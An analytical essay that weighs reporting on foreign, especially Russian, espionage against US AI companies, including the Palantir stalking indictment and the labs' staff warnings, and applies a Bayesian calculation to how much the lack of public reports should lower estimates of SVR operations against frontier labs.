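The state could also benefit from attackers it didn't send. GTG-50020 had considered selling stolen data on criminal forums, where anyone can buy it. If the attackers had got into an unreleased model and offered to share the access, an SVR intermediary could have bought it, and Anthropic and the sellers might not have known. Criminals might also go after something because they have heard that a government would pay for it. There is no published sign of either in this case.

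### What the New York Times found about Russia

On 2 December 2026 the New York Times reported that foreign spies were targeting the leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. According to *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, the Times named Russia among those responsible, along with China, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. The Times based its account on court records and on interviews with more than 20 people, among them security experts, staff at the companies and former law enforcement officials.

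Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of the same investigation, lists the cases. Two are the Google engineer who copied designs for a Chinese start-up and the Saudi employee of OpenAI accused of bugging a conference room. In a third, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near his own, and turned up near his hotel the next day. Google's security team told him she was very probably a spy, but Key4biz doesn't say for whom.

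The one Russian case in the summary concerns Palantir, the American software company that supplies the Maven system to the US military. Palantir uses other companies' AI models in its products and does not develop frontier models itself, so no named case behind Russia's place on the list involves a frontier developer. Interviewees may have said more about Russia than the paper could publish, but readers can't judge that.

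A member of Google's security team said that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses friendship or romance to get secrets, had almost doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at staff in the AI division. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, because people recently warned about spies are quicker to report a friendly stranger. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts in the 2025 fiscal year to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities cleared to handle secrets, about 7% more than the year before. Neither figure is specific to Russia.

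Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* summarises an article from The Times, in which five American intelligence experts said that China and Russia use seduction, among other methods, to get inside the American technology industry. One of them, Mulvenon, who has studied espionage for three decades, said that American culture and law prevent the United States from using the tactic, which gives China and Russia an advantage. This is informed opinion about what Russian services are willing to do, and it would apply to an AI lab as much as to any other technology company.

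### The man outside Palantir's office

The Palantir case offers the most detailed public account of alleged Russian spying on technology workers in Silicon Valley. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) lists the charges as acting, and conspiring to act, as an agent of a foreign government, interstate stalking, and identity-document fraud. He has not stood trial. The indictment doesn't name the company, but Martin's *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (2026) identifies it as Palantir.

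According to the investigators, D'iu's handlers recruited him through Telegram, and he entered the United States illegally from Mexico in the summer. The handlers told him he was working for "the Motherland" and that the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine. He photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés near the Palo Alto office and carried equipment that the handlers could control remotely to collect data from employees nearby. The court filings don't say whether the handlers obtained any. He received three payments of $15,000 in cash.

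The handlers also sent him profiles of employees, including an executive, that listed their relatives, careers, home addresses, and "strengths and weaknesses". Prosecutors say the purpose was harassment as well as spying. A list of someone's weaknesses would help to frighten them, but a recruiter would also want one before making an approach.

For nearly 30 miles on 3 September, D'iu followed a woman who worked there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). She tried to lose him and he ran a red light to keep up, so she called the police. He told them he had wanted to ask her on a date. The FBI searched his home and took him into custody in October.

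Prosecutors attribute the operation to the Russian government but don't say which service ran it. It was clumsy and looks little like the patient work that Western agencies attribute to the SVR. But a service that uses disposable people accepts some clumsiness, so any of the three could have hired him. If the charges are true, the operation needed only a smuggler, a rented car and a phone, and no diplomatic cover.

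His handlers cared about Palantir because of the war. A lab might attract the same attention if Ukraine's army used its models or if it helped build weapons for that army, regardless of how good the models were.

### What the labs tell their staff

The precautions OpenAI teaches its employees fit the Palantir case surprisingly well. Mint reports that the company tells them to use screen protectors on public transport, to wear nothing with its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has compromised the cleaners or kitchen staff. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. According to Key4biz, the companies also advise staff not to drink alone in hotel bars, and some have discussed whether to stop sending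 single men to conferences abroad.

Staff warnings are only modest evidence of spying, and weaker evidence of Russian spying. They are easy to give, and a sensible company would give them before anything had happened. OpenAI's training covers competitors as well as states, and AI companies do have disputes over employees who take files to their next job. Musk's xAI, for example, has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI. Mint doesn't report that the labs have told staff about a known Russian operation against them.

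Key4biz reports that investigators in the OpenAI bugging case allegedly found hundreds of audio files on Abdulrahman Alfozan's personal computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, one of them with representatives of a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. If the allegation is true, one employee recorded dozens of meetings before anyone stopped him.

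### How much silence should change someone's mind

If someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that the SVR has run an operation against a frontier lab, the lack of any reported operation should lower that estimate. How far it should fall depends on how often such an operation would go unreported.

Suppose that, before considering the lack of reports, there was a 50% chance that the SVR ran an operation against a lab in the past few years. If 70% of operations stay unreported, the lack of a report lowers that chance to 41%. Out of 200 such cases, 170 would have no report, and the SVR would have run an operation in 70 of those. If only 30% of operations stay unreported, the chance falls to 23%.

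If *p* is the estimated probability of an operation before considering the lack of reports, and *q* is the chance that an operation stays unreported, the updated probability is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). This assumes there are no false reports.

| Estimate before considering the silence | If 30% stay unreported | If 70% stay unreported | If 90% stay unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 15% | 18% |
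| 50% | 23% | 41% | 47% |
| 80% | 55% | 74% | 78% |

The starting estimate matters at least as much as the lack of a known break-in. Someone who starts at 80% because the SVR has strong reasons to be interested still ends above 50% in every column. The table starts at even odds only to make the arithmetic clear.

The lack of a known break-in is stronger evidence against a campaign of several operations than against a single one. If the SVR had run three independent operations, each with a 70% chance of staying unreported, all three would stay hidden about 34% of the time, and a 50% prior probability of such a campaign would fall to about 26%. In practice the drop would be smaller, because a service good enough to hide one operation can probably hide the others.

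### What past discoveries suggest about the figure

The SVR's known operations usually came out within a year. SolarWinds came out about eight months after the first tampered updates, and Microsoft noticed the break-in to its email after about seven weeks. If every operation took eight months to come out, and the SVR had started operations at a steady rate over the past three years, only those from the last eight months would still be hidden. That is 8 out of 36 months, or 22%, which is below both figures.

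If the SVR became interested in the labs only recently, a much larger share of its operations would still be hidden. With operations spread evenly over the past year and an eight-month delay before discovery, the hidden share would be 67%. Slower discovery would also raise the share. The hackers may have been inside SolarWinds from January 2019, nearly two years before anyone noticed, and a 22-month delay would leave 61% of three years' operations hidden.

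These delays come only from operations that were eventually found. Nobody knows how many were never found, or were found and kept quiet. Assuming an eight-month delay over a three-year period, 30% of operations would be unreported if about one in ten never became public, and 70% if about three in five never did. Past delays alone therefore support a figure near 30%, and the case for 70% depends on operations that leave no record.

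There are decent reasons to think that many spying operations never become public. The police found D'iu because he chased a frightened woman across the San Francisco Peninsula. If he had only sat in cafés photographing screens, he might not have been caught. The public learned of the SVR's network in the Dutch high-tech sector because the Dutch service had been watching it and chose to announce it. American counterintelligence may also be stretched. NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026) reports, citing five unnamed people, that in many FBI field offices the squads that look for foreign spies have only 50% to 60% of their positions filled. The FBI says this is false and that its counterintelligence task forces have grown to more than 1,500 people.

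A break-in can also become public without anyone blaming the SVR. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators used to treat great skill as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic thinks AI has made skill an unreliable clue. An SVR team that used stolen access keys might look like a criminal group or a paying customer. Labs also withhold some information. Anthropic told reporters that it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, according to the Khaleej Times.

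People who work in security tend to assume that a large share of cases stays hidden. Austin Berglas, who used to run the FBI's cyber division in New York, thinks the public cases are a small part of the total, especially in AI. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments to companies, told The Wall Street Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". Taken literally, that would mean 86% of cases go unreported, so someone who started with a 50% estimate that the SVR had broken in would lower it only to 46% after seeing no public report. But Watt wasn't offering a statistic, and he profits when companies worry.

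However, the victims of the SVR's best-known operations went public. FireEye disclosed its breach about two weeks after it started investigating, and Microsoft disclosed its own within days. Reporters, Congress and former employees scrutinize the labs more closely than they did either company, and OpenAI has disclosed embarrassing incidents involving its agents. A lab that found the SVR in its network would probably tell the government, and the news would have a fair chance of getting out.

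The chance that an operation would stay unknown probably varies a good deal by type. For copying a large model's weights, which a lab might well notice, 30% seems a reasonable guess, or at least closer than 70%. An operation that used a lab to reach its customers would give each customer a chance to raise the alarm, as FireEye did. Reading a few executives' mail is harder to spot, although Microsoft detected it in seven weeks, and around 50% seems fair. For an employee who answers a friendly consultant's questions over dinner, even 70% may be too low. At 90%, the lack of a known case would lower a 50% estimate that this had happened only to about 47%.
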